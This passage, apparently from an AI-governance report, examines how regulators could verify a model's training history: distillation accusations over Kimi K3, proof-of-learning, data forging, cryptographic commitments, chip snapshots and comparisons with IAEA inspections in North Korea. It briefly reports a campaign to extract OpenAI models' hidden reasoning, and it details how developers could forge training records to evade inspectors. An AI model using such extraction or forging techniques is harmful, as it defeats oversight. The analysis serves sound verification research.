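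The finished Kimi K3 model did little to settle whether Moonshot had trained it by distillation. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and US officials soon accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked some of these attempts to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

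China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain their success. That argument is weak, because Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests that a developer can switch to a new teacher within a day. The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because the accusers have published conclusions from their logs but not enough of the logs for others to check those conclusions.

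Even complete and accurate access logs would cover only teachers that a provider offers over the internet. If a developer runs an open model on its own chips, or uses a secret model of its own, only the developer has logs of the teacher's answers.

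## Training records written or altered after the fact

A developer's own training record covers much of what a provider's access logs miss. A complete record contains the starting weights, the order of the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, so it describes every step from the first random numbers to the finished model. But developers usually hand over such records only when someone asks, as Upstage did with its logs, and by then they have had time to change them. A developer who trained the model can start from the true record and alter only the entries it wants to hide, while someone who never trained it, such as a thief, would have to invent a whole record.

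### Repeating a sample of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check a training record without repeating all of the training. The method is meant for ownership disputes and for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the settings and the examples in each batch. Later, an inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training up to the next one, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The two usually differ slightly, so the inspector sets a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match.

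Checking a record by repeating part of the training can take little computation. Jia and colleagues trained one of their test networks, an image classifier called ResNet-20, for 200 passes through its data with 390 updates in each, or 78,000 updates in total. An inspector who repeated ten updates from every pass would do 2.6% of the original work. They suggest that the inspector choose the stretches in which the weights changed most, because an invented record is likely to contain an implausible jump.

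The inspector can't check the record by repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights, because tiny rounding errors grow during training. When Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 with the same starting weights, batches and settings, the final weights were 96% as far from the originals as the weights of a network trained from a different random start. When they reset the model to the recorded weights before every update, the largest difference was only 0.1% of that distance. The inspector therefore has to restart from a recorded checkpoint before the errors become large.

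A thief might claim that the stolen model's weights were the random weights training started from, then add a few updates. Jia and colleagues therefore test whether the first checkpoint's weights follow the random distribution the developer claims to have used. ResNet-20 failed this test after about seven updates, when it classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If training did start from an earlier model, Jia and colleagues require a record for that model too, and so on back to random weights. Each extra record gives an honest developer another chance to fail. If an inspector accepts an honest record 95% of the time, all five records in a chain will pass only 77% of the time.

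*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a valid training record would take at least as much compute as training the model, but later researchers found that producing false records could take little compute.

### The same update from different data

European privacy law lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company that has trained a model on the data may have to show that the model no longer depends on it, and retraining without the data is expensive. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a dishonest company could keep the model and all its checkpoints and claim that other data had produced them.

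A false training record can pass inspection because each update is an average over a batch, and different texts or images can produce the same average change in the weights. A developer who trained on one batch could record another that produces the same change, and an inspector who repeated the step would get the recorded weights. Researchers call this data forging. Thudi and colleagues compare it to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks when two friends own identical sets, so nobody can tell from the castle whose bricks were used.

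They also proved that close substitutes exist under fairly general conditions. If a batch contains b randomly chosen examples, the probability that its average differs from the long-run average by ε or more is at most

σ² / (bε²)

where σ² measures how much the changes vary from one example to another. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1 for a batch of 100, which is no help, but 1% for a batch of 10,000. Large batches from the same source therefore produce nearly the same update, whichever examples they contain. For any tolerance above zero, a developer with unlimited data and a free choice of batch size can find a substitute. The proof assumes that the real and substitute data come from the same source, so it would cover swapping some news articles for others, but not passing off novels as computer code.

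In an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches containing a particular image with batches that did not contain it. With 1,000 images per batch, the recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that an inspector can audit only the process that produced a model. If they are right, nobody can establish from a model's weights, or even from a full set of checkpoints, that a developer trained it on certain data.

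Data forging doesn't change the compute of the recorded run, because the altered record has the same number of updates and the same batch sizes. But if a developer used it to replace a teacher model's text with ordinary text, it could hide a large part of the lineage compute.

### Honest errors and altered batches

An error of 10⁻⁶ looks suspicious only if errors are usually smaller when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 gives 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the software picks whichever method seems fastest at the time, so the order can change from one run to the next.

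In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these honest errors. They trained four small networks on tables, images and film reviews, saved every checkpoint and recomputed each one ten times. The recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by at most about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit training and by up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

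The researchers then altered the records with published forging methods, including the one from Thudi and colleagues. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the honest level in 32-bit training and about 100 times in bfloat16. An inspector who knew the honest level would have rejected these records easily. Even the 10⁻⁶ error that Thudi and colleagues achieved is about 100 times the honest error for the same kind of digit network, which was around 10⁻⁸ on a single type of chip.

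Replacing a single example is harder to detect because the rest of the batch stays the same. In bfloat16, with one example in a hundred replaced, the error was sometimes about the same size as the error from an accurate record. In the more precise formats, replacing one example made the error about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large as that from an accurate record. The size of the error depended largely on how well the model already predicted the example. An example that it predicts well barely changes the weights, so replacing it has little effect.

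Early in training, a model predicts few examples well. A developer who used an example in every pass through the data would have to hide it at the beginning of training as well as the end, and would probably leave a large error somewhere. This safeguard is weaker for language models, because their developers often use most of the text only once.

The inspector may also have different chips from the developer. Suliman and colleagues tested the effect of this with the digit network on two types of Nvidia chip, the Tesla V100 and the RTX 4090. The table gives the approximate size of the largest honest errors.

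| Chip used for the check | Ordinary settings | Deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| The other type | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic settings make a chip add numbers in the same order every time. These settings removed the error when both runs used the same type of chip but increased it when the runs used different types, since each type can have its own fixed order. An inspector who measured errors of 10⁻⁸ on their own chips and set the tolerance there would reject the records of an honest developer who had used the other type. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would avoid this mistake but would also accept some altered records that a stricter check would catch.

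### Demanding an exact match

Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, argues against accepting any error. With the same random seed, software and hardware, training is deterministic, so an honest repetition should match the record exactly. The zero in the table supports this. Suliman and colleagues agree that this rule may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models, but consider it unrealistic in general because the original hardware is often unavailable.

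An exact match would still prove little if another batch could produce the same update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for this based on odd and even numbers. Suppose the computer stores every change as a whole number of tiny units, and three examples would change a model's three weights by (3, 2, 4), (2, 5, 6) and (4, 2, 1). Only the first example has an odd number in the first position, so adding it to a batch or removing it switches the total for the first weight between odd and even. The second example does the same to the second weight, and the third to the third. Two different batches of these examples therefore can't have the same totals. With thousands of examples, a standard method from linear algebra can check whether any selection of them gives even totals for every weight. If none does, no other batch of those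 examples can produce the same update.

Baluta applied the test to 55 checkpoints from three image networks, using 25,600 training images for each checkpoint. The test ruled out an exact substitute every time. Baluta also varied the precision on five checkpoints of the digit network. The test was inconclusive for all five at up to 13 binary digits after the point, and it ruled out substitutes for all five only above 20 digits.

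The result applies to fixed-point arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter, but developers normally train with floating-point numbers, where it does. The test needs more weights than training examples and considers only substitutes from the dataset the developer released. It is also slow, taking over two and a half hours per checkpoint for the largest network, which had 5.7 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one checkpoint of Qwen3-8B would take about five months on the same computer, although Baluta notes that faster algorithms exist.

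Baluta also continued training from approximately forged checkpoints and found that the resulting models drifted from the originals. A close match is therefore different from an exact one, but an inspector can't use this drift to recognise forgeries, because honest rounding errors grow too. In one case, adding the same numbers in a different order changed the weights by less than 10⁻¹³, and after five more passes through the data the difference had reached 3 × 10⁻³.

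### How rare suitable substitutes are

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) consider all possible data points, including those in no existing dataset. They measure the volume of the set of points whose update is within a tolerance ε of the original. For linear regression and networks with one layer, this volume shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For a broader class of models, they prove an upper bound proportional to

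ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a data point, such as the pixels in an image, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the update. If d is 100 and r is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would practically never find a substitute by chance and would need unusual data, which an inspector could detect with statistical tests.

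Substitutes aren't necessarily hard to find just because they occupy a tiny volume. Good models also occupy a tiny part of the space of possible weights, and training routinely finds them. The result doesn't apply directly to language models, because it treats data as continuous, while text consists of separate tokens.

Thudi and colleagues found substitutes that were ordinary images of digits. This result and the claim that a forger needs unusual data can both be correct, because Thudi and colleagues keep the tolerance fixed and enlarge the batches, while Dixit and colleagues keep the batch fixed and tighten the tolerance. Language models are trained on very large batches (about 2 million tokens per update in the PolyPythias runs), which favours the forger, so an inspector would need a strict tolerance.

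### What a checked record can establish

The experiments suggest that a developer using known methods is unlikely to be able to replace whole batches unnoticed, but they give much weaker evidence against replacing single documents. They were also very small, and the largest network in the forging experiments had 5,742,986 weights, about 1/1,400 as many as Qwen3-8B. Developers often train language models in bfloat16, the format with the smallest gap between honest and forged errors. Some use FP8, which is even less precise and which Suliman and colleagues didn't test.

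How much of a run an inspector has to repeat depends on what the inspector is trying to establish. A state that had used its chips to train a secret model might overstate the compute of a declared one to account for the missing time. If it invented a tenth of the steps in the record, and every invented step would fail the check, repeating 50 randomly chosen steps would expose it with a probability of 99.5%. If a developer instead altered one step in a million to hide a single document, the same 50 checks would find the change with a probability of only 0.005%. Spot checks can support a compute figure because a large error requires many false steps. Suliman and colleagues point out that an inspector has to recompute every step to prove exactly which data a developer used. That takes as much compute as the original run.

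Even a record that passes every check may leave out most of the compute behind a model, because repeating the recorded steps can confirm that they are correct but not that the record is complete. An honest record for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student would contain random starting weights, a trillion tokens of text and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and an inspector could reproduce every step. It would omit the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the student's teacher. Jia and colleagues require records for earlier models whose weights the developer reused, but not for models that wrote the training text. The record would also omit failed runs and abandoned branches.

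What a developer has already published also limits how it can rewrite a record. Baluta points out that a developer that released only the final weights can later choose both a dataset and a series of checkpoints to match. If it also released the dataset and the checkpoints, it can change only the record of which examples went into each batch. A commitment published during training would restrict the developer further, because it would fix the order of the data before anyone asked about it.

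## Committing to a training run while it happens

A developer can lock in its training record before anyone asks about it, without showing it to anyone, by publishing a cryptographic commitment. This is a short code calculated from the record, and in practice no other record will match it.

### How a commitment works

Suppose Ann and Ben play rock, paper, scissors by email. Whoever goes second can always win, so Ann first sends a code that fixes her choice without revealing it. She gets the code from a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. Ben replies "paper", Ann reveals that she chose "scissors", and Ben hashes that word to check it against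 her code.

Ben could cheat by hashing all three words and checking which hash matches Ann's. So Ann adds a long random number to her word before hashing it, and reveals both at the end.

A training record can take up thousands of terabytes, and a developer won't want to reveal all of it to prove one entry. The developer can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of the record separately, hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and repeating until only one code is left. With 10,000 pieces, the developer can prove that a piece belongs to the record by revealing that piece and 14 codes, without revealing the other 9,999 pieces.

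A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, so an inspector still has to check that the recorded training leads to the recorded weights. The commitment helps because the developer has to settle on any lies before it knows what the inspector will test.

### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit's system for checking whether large training runs follow the rules, including runs in a rival country, needs a record that the developer doesn't write, so the chips make it. A large model's weights are spread over many chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies its part of the weights to the developer's storage, and saves a hash of that part where the developer can't change it. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume an average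 of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

Before training, the developer commits to the training settings and the order of the data by hashing them. The chips store this hash as well as hashes of the weight snapshots, which proves that the commitment came before the snapshots. When an inspector later finds a snapshot's hash on a chip, the developer has to supply the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The starting weights must come from a public formula and a short seed. Otherwise, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

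The inspector doesn't need to see the data or the weights, because the two sides check the transcript on a small cluster of chips that both trust, with no outside connection, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. Shavit left open how to make this check reliable. Earlier work on training records considered a thief who wanted to forge a record for less than the cost of training, but a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice that cost.

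### Letting the data choose the seed

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, propose a way to do the missing check. Before training, the developer hashes every text in its dataset, adds a number r of its own choice, and hashes the whole list to get the seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the texts, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the texts, and a small set of texts that the developer keeps out of training for later comparison. Because r has 32 bits, the developer can choose among about 4.3 billion seeds for the same dataset, but it can't aim for particular starting weights or a particular order. Changing one letter in one text changes the starting weights and the entire order.

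The scheme of Choi and colleagues requires a developer to commit to the whole dataset before the first update. This makes data forging much harder than committing to each batch during training would. A forger looks for other data that would change the current weights in the same way, and so has to know those weights. A developer that committed to its batches one at a time could find the substitute data before committing to it. Under the scheme, the later weights don't exist yet when the developer has to commit. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this makes forging harder, not a proof.

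The seed also rules out a secret start from an earlier checkpoint, because that checkpoint's weights would not match the starting weights that the developer's dataset and r produce.

After training, the inspector receives the data, the settings and the checkpoints. A model predicts the texts it has just trained on slightly better than other texts, so the inspector takes 1% of the texts from each segment (the training between two checkpoints) and measures how much the model improved on them. If the record is accurate, the model should have improved more on most of these texts than on the typical training text over the same segment.

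A related test gives an upper limit on how many of a segment's texts the developer skipped. The inspector finds the 10% of held-out texts on which the model improved least. If the developer had skipped all of the segment's texts, the model's improvement on about 10% of them would fall in the same range. If only 5% fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about half of them.

These tests add 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They require four loss calculations for each text in a 1% sample, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. The inspector then repeats the training of any segment that looks suspicious, plus some chosen at random, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. If the weights moved a distance of 10 during a segment and the repeated training ends 0.2 away from the saved checkpoint,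 the error is 2%, which the inspector compares with the agreed tolerance.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, and on published Pythia checkpoints. The tests could distinguish a complete segment from one missing only 5% of its texts. They also exposed records that joined two separate runs or contained invented checkpoints. The memorisation effect was weak near the end of training for a 70-million-parameter model but still clear for one with a billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

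Added texts are harder to find, because the inspector doesn't have them and can't test whether the model remembers them. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. Smaller additions could go unnoticed, so the method can't establish that a developer avoided a particular copyrighted book. A serious omission for current models is reinforcement learning, which the method doesn't cover because the model writes its own training text during the run, so nobody can hash it in advance.

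### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a record has 10,000 segments, and the inspector repeats k of them at random. If a share f of the segments is false and every false one fails the check, the inspector finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f = 1% of the segments are false and the inspector checks k = 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one segment is false, the chance that the 300 include it is 3%.

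| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | Chance of finding one with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 30% |

The 300 checks take 3% as much compute as the original run, and the 3,000 checks take 30%. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 300 checks would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as training Qwen3-8B. To find a single false segment with 95% probability, the inspector would have to repeat 9,500 segments, which takes almost as much compute as repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues therefore also want a test that takes little enough compute for an inspector to apply it to every segment.

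The arithmetic holds only if the developer can't predict which segments the inspector will choose. If it could, it would make those 300 accurate and falsify the rest. So the inspector must choose them after the developer has committed to all 10,000.

### Repeating a run on different chips

Even an honest repeat of the training run gives slightly different weights on another type of chip, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a forger can exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, instead remove the differences by having the trainer calculate in 64-bit precision and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The chips disagree only in the last digits, which rounding usually removes.

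Rounding fails to make two chips' results match when a result lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, one might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the other calculated 2.5001 and rounded it to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the results near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

Srivastava and colleagues used this log to obtain identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step.

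The log's size would be a big problem at larger scale. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log needed about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3-8B would fill about 1.4 million terabytes, and larger layers would need more. Almost none of the entries were needed, so a method that predicted the useful ones could save most of the space.

The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone assumes the trainer was honest unless a customer complains. If one does, an auditor repeats the whole run, and the trainer and auditor each build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. If the final codes differ, they follow the differing branches down the tree. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find where the two runs first differ, and a judge has to repeat only that segment. This makes sense for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune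 a small model. For a frontier run, an audit would double the compute, and the developer would have to trust the auditor with its weights.

### Checking a run without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Existing systems can prove that a model gave a particular answer, or that a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters was correct. Applying such methods to a whole training run would be impractical, as one published estimate puts the extra computation at 500,000 times that of the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that developers could avoid most of this extra computation by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a run.

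In their design, the developer publishes one code before training:

h = H(H(specification) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(w₀))

The specification describes a complete training step, R is the top code of a Merkle tree, w₀ is the starting weights, and ∥ joins the codes. The auditor then picks some texts from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one step on them as specified. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between the machines, hash the traffic. Without the taps, a developer could invent consistent codes for a run that never took place.

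The auditor also commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the developer's record is closed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove, so neither side can influence the choice after seeing the other's codes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. They measured this part at 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 chips, but the other costs are estimates. Proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. An auditor would therefore mostly ask about single operations, at about $12 each.

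Nobody has built the whole system. The paper lists thirteen open problems and puts a deployable proof of concept about three years away. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic. If that proved impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the method. The method also covers only dense pretraining in one data centre, so it would not yet work for a mixture-of-experts model such as Solar, or for the reinforcement learning that separates OpenAI's o3 from GPT-4o.

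In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya (2026) assumes that two rival states will never trust each other's chips. In the proposed system, network taps hash all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside. The developer keeps the traffic and a record of what the servers were doing at each moment. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. Computers belonging to each side repeat the work there, and the result leaves the room only if the computers agree. Both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as glass-fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

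Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, not estimates. The system also needs continuous monitoring of the cables, the perimeter and everyone who enters the data centre. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for specialists to criticise.

In both designs, it is hard to decide what to do when a check fails, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours, so an honest record of that run would contain steps that nobody can reproduce. Cankaya warns that a cheat could blame every mismatch on the hardware, while an agreement that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon collapse.

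### What an early commitment leaves open

Commitments published during training stop a developer from rewriting its record later, but they show nothing about runs that it never mentioned. Shavit points out that under a voluntary version of the scheme, companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs and still train other models in secret.

One of those models could be the teacher behind a declared run, as with the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student. The commitment would fix the text that the teacher generated, but a hash of that text doesn't show what generated it.

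A developer can also commit to several runs and later open only the most convenient one. Ann could cheat in the same way by sending Ben three codes, one each for rock, paper and scissors. Ben can refuse more than one code, but a regulator can't limit a developer to one training run, because honest developers often abandon runs. The regulator could instead make the developer number its commitments and eventually explain each one. This would still miss any run the developer never committed to.

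Stricter tests of the declared record won't reliably reveal an undeclared run, because such a run need not leave any trace there. But every run uses chips, so a regulator that knows how many chips a developer has can add up the chip time used by the declared work and ask how the developer used the rest.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100 chips, which provide 4.5 million chip-days over 90 days. The developer's records show 2.7 million chip-days of training, 1.4 million of serving customers and 200,000 of repairs, which leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. The records cover almost 96% of the chip time, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, the missing chip-days could supply 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times the training compute of Qwen3-8B.

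The same account covers a developer that makes several commitments and opens only one. If the other runs took place, they used chip time that the opened record doesn't explain. If they didn't, their records should fail when an inspector repeats some of the segments.

The regulator also has to know how heavily the chips were used. A developer could exaggerate how long a declared run took and use the spare time for something else. Repeating a segment of the run on the same type of chip and timing it would probably expose a large exaggeration. In a 2026 test that estimated FLOP from hardware signals, the median error rose to about 25% under adversarial workloads, which would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example.

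To connect training records to chips, Shavit has an inspector pick a chip at random from a register of owners, check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes. The developer has to match every hash to a declared run, so a secret run would show up as a hash that matches no record.

The number of inspections needed depends on how much of the developer's hardware the secret run occupies. Suppose the limit on training compute is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that much by continuing to train for another year. The extra training would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4%, running at their full rated speed. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in any 30 days, so a chip chosen at random from all 100,000 has a 3.8% chance of containing evidence. About 60 inspections spread over the year would have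 a 90% chance of finding some. If the limit were lower, the secret run would occupy fewer chips, and the inspector would need to do many more inspections.

| Compute limit in FLOP | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

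The last column matters when several companies might each lend a few chips to a shared secret run, because an inspector would have to treat all their chips as one stock. For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit calculates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors.

All of this depends on the register. Shavit thinks a register is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make good enough chips in 2023. An international body could count the chips there and track who owned each one, including later sales and losses. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the security features that the snapshots require. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to tell such work apart from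 training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer allowed into the system.

A register also can't account for chip time from before it existed. A model trained in secret beforehand could be used as a teacher for declared models years later, and none of the new records would reveal it. To rule that out, a regulator would have to reconstruct how the developer had used its chips, much as nuclear inspectors reconstruct a state's past production.

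## Nuclear declarations in North Korea and South Africa

In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had to check what nuclear work North Korea and South Africa had done before they let its inspectors in. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The agency then checks whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amounts, and complete, meaning that the state has no other material. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring the material the state shows them, but to check completeness they have to look for material it hasn't shown them.

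Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the materials that matter most, because bombs need one or the other. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant then has to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but inspections only began in May 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium at its Yongbyon complex in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the declared amount as about 100 grams, too little for a bomb. North Korea said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods used in a small reactor that had started up in 1986.

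Inspectors took swabs from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. After t years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom is about

2^(t/14.3) − 1

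This gives about 5 americium atoms per 100 plutonium-241 atoms after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. If all the plutonium came from one campaign in 1990, the swabs should have given about the same age. According to Albright, the swabs indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The IAEA also compared the plutonium with the waste from the separation plant. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Chemical separation doesn't change this share, so the separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should match if both came from the same rods. They didn't match, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel too. The fuel had also received more irradiation than North Korea had declared.

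North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had overlooked uneven irradiation inside the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few mismatches, but not those in the glove boxes. That seems right, since mixing in a waste tank can't change the age of plutonium in a glove box.

The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they didn't show how much plutonium was missing. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency told North Korea that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms". Albright estimates from the share of plutonium-240 that each tonne of the fuel contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. An inspector also has to know how many tonnes the plant processed to calculate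 the total. Similarly, an inspector with an AI model's file knows the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough for North Korea to unload at least half of the reactor's fuel. Albright's totals differ widely depending on what happened during that shutdown.

| Assumption | Plutonium in the fuel |
|---|---|
| North Korea removed only the damaged rods it declared | 0.13 kg |
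| It removed half the fuel in 1989 | 7 kg |
| It removed all the fuel in 1989 | 14 kg |
| The reactor ran at 80% of capacity from 1986 to 1994 | 53 kg |

The last row is an upper limit based on the reactor's power. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so at 25 megawatts and 80% of capacity it makes 25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms, a year. This figure is calculated from the equipment rather than the product, like a limit on training compute calculated from a developer's number of chips. Albright concludes that North Korea may have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The IAEA's inspectors also considered the possibility that North Korea had processed some extra fuel from a research reactor and gained at most a few tens of grams.

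The amount of waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The IAEA's director general said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic metres, and 10 kilograms about 2,000. American satellite photos showed what looked like two disguised waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a two-storey building whose lower floor North Korea had buried in earth. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992, before they received the photos, and had seen what looked like an ordinary one-storey building.

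North Korea refused to let inspectors return or take samples, saying the sites were military. In March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty, but it later suspended the decision. The IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access. It also found that the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had made a bomb.

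In 1994 North Korea destroyed much of the remaining evidence when it unloaded the reactor. The IAEA had wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, to see whether they had been there since 1986 or only since 1989. Rods in the centre receive several times as much irradiation as those near the edge, so an inspector can learn little about how long a rod was in the reactor without knowing its position. North Korea unloaded the fuel quickly and only then offered samples from a storage pond, when nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. It then agreed to freeze the programme, but did not agree to let the IAEA investigate its past activity. Years later it left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

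### Nuclear archaeology

The reactor itself also contained evidence of its past. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed a way to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made over its lifetime from permanent parts of its core. In reactors like North Korea's, the fuel sits in channels through a large block of graphite, which slows the neutrons down. The graphite contains tiny amounts of other elements, such as calcium and nickel. Some of the neutrons turn atoms of calcium-40 into calcium-41, which hardly exists in nature and has a half-life of 103,000 years. Almost none of it decays during the reactor's lifetime, so it accumulates in proportion to the total number of neutrons. As long as only a small share of the atoms has changed,

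calcium-41 atoms / calcium-40 atoms ≈ σΦ

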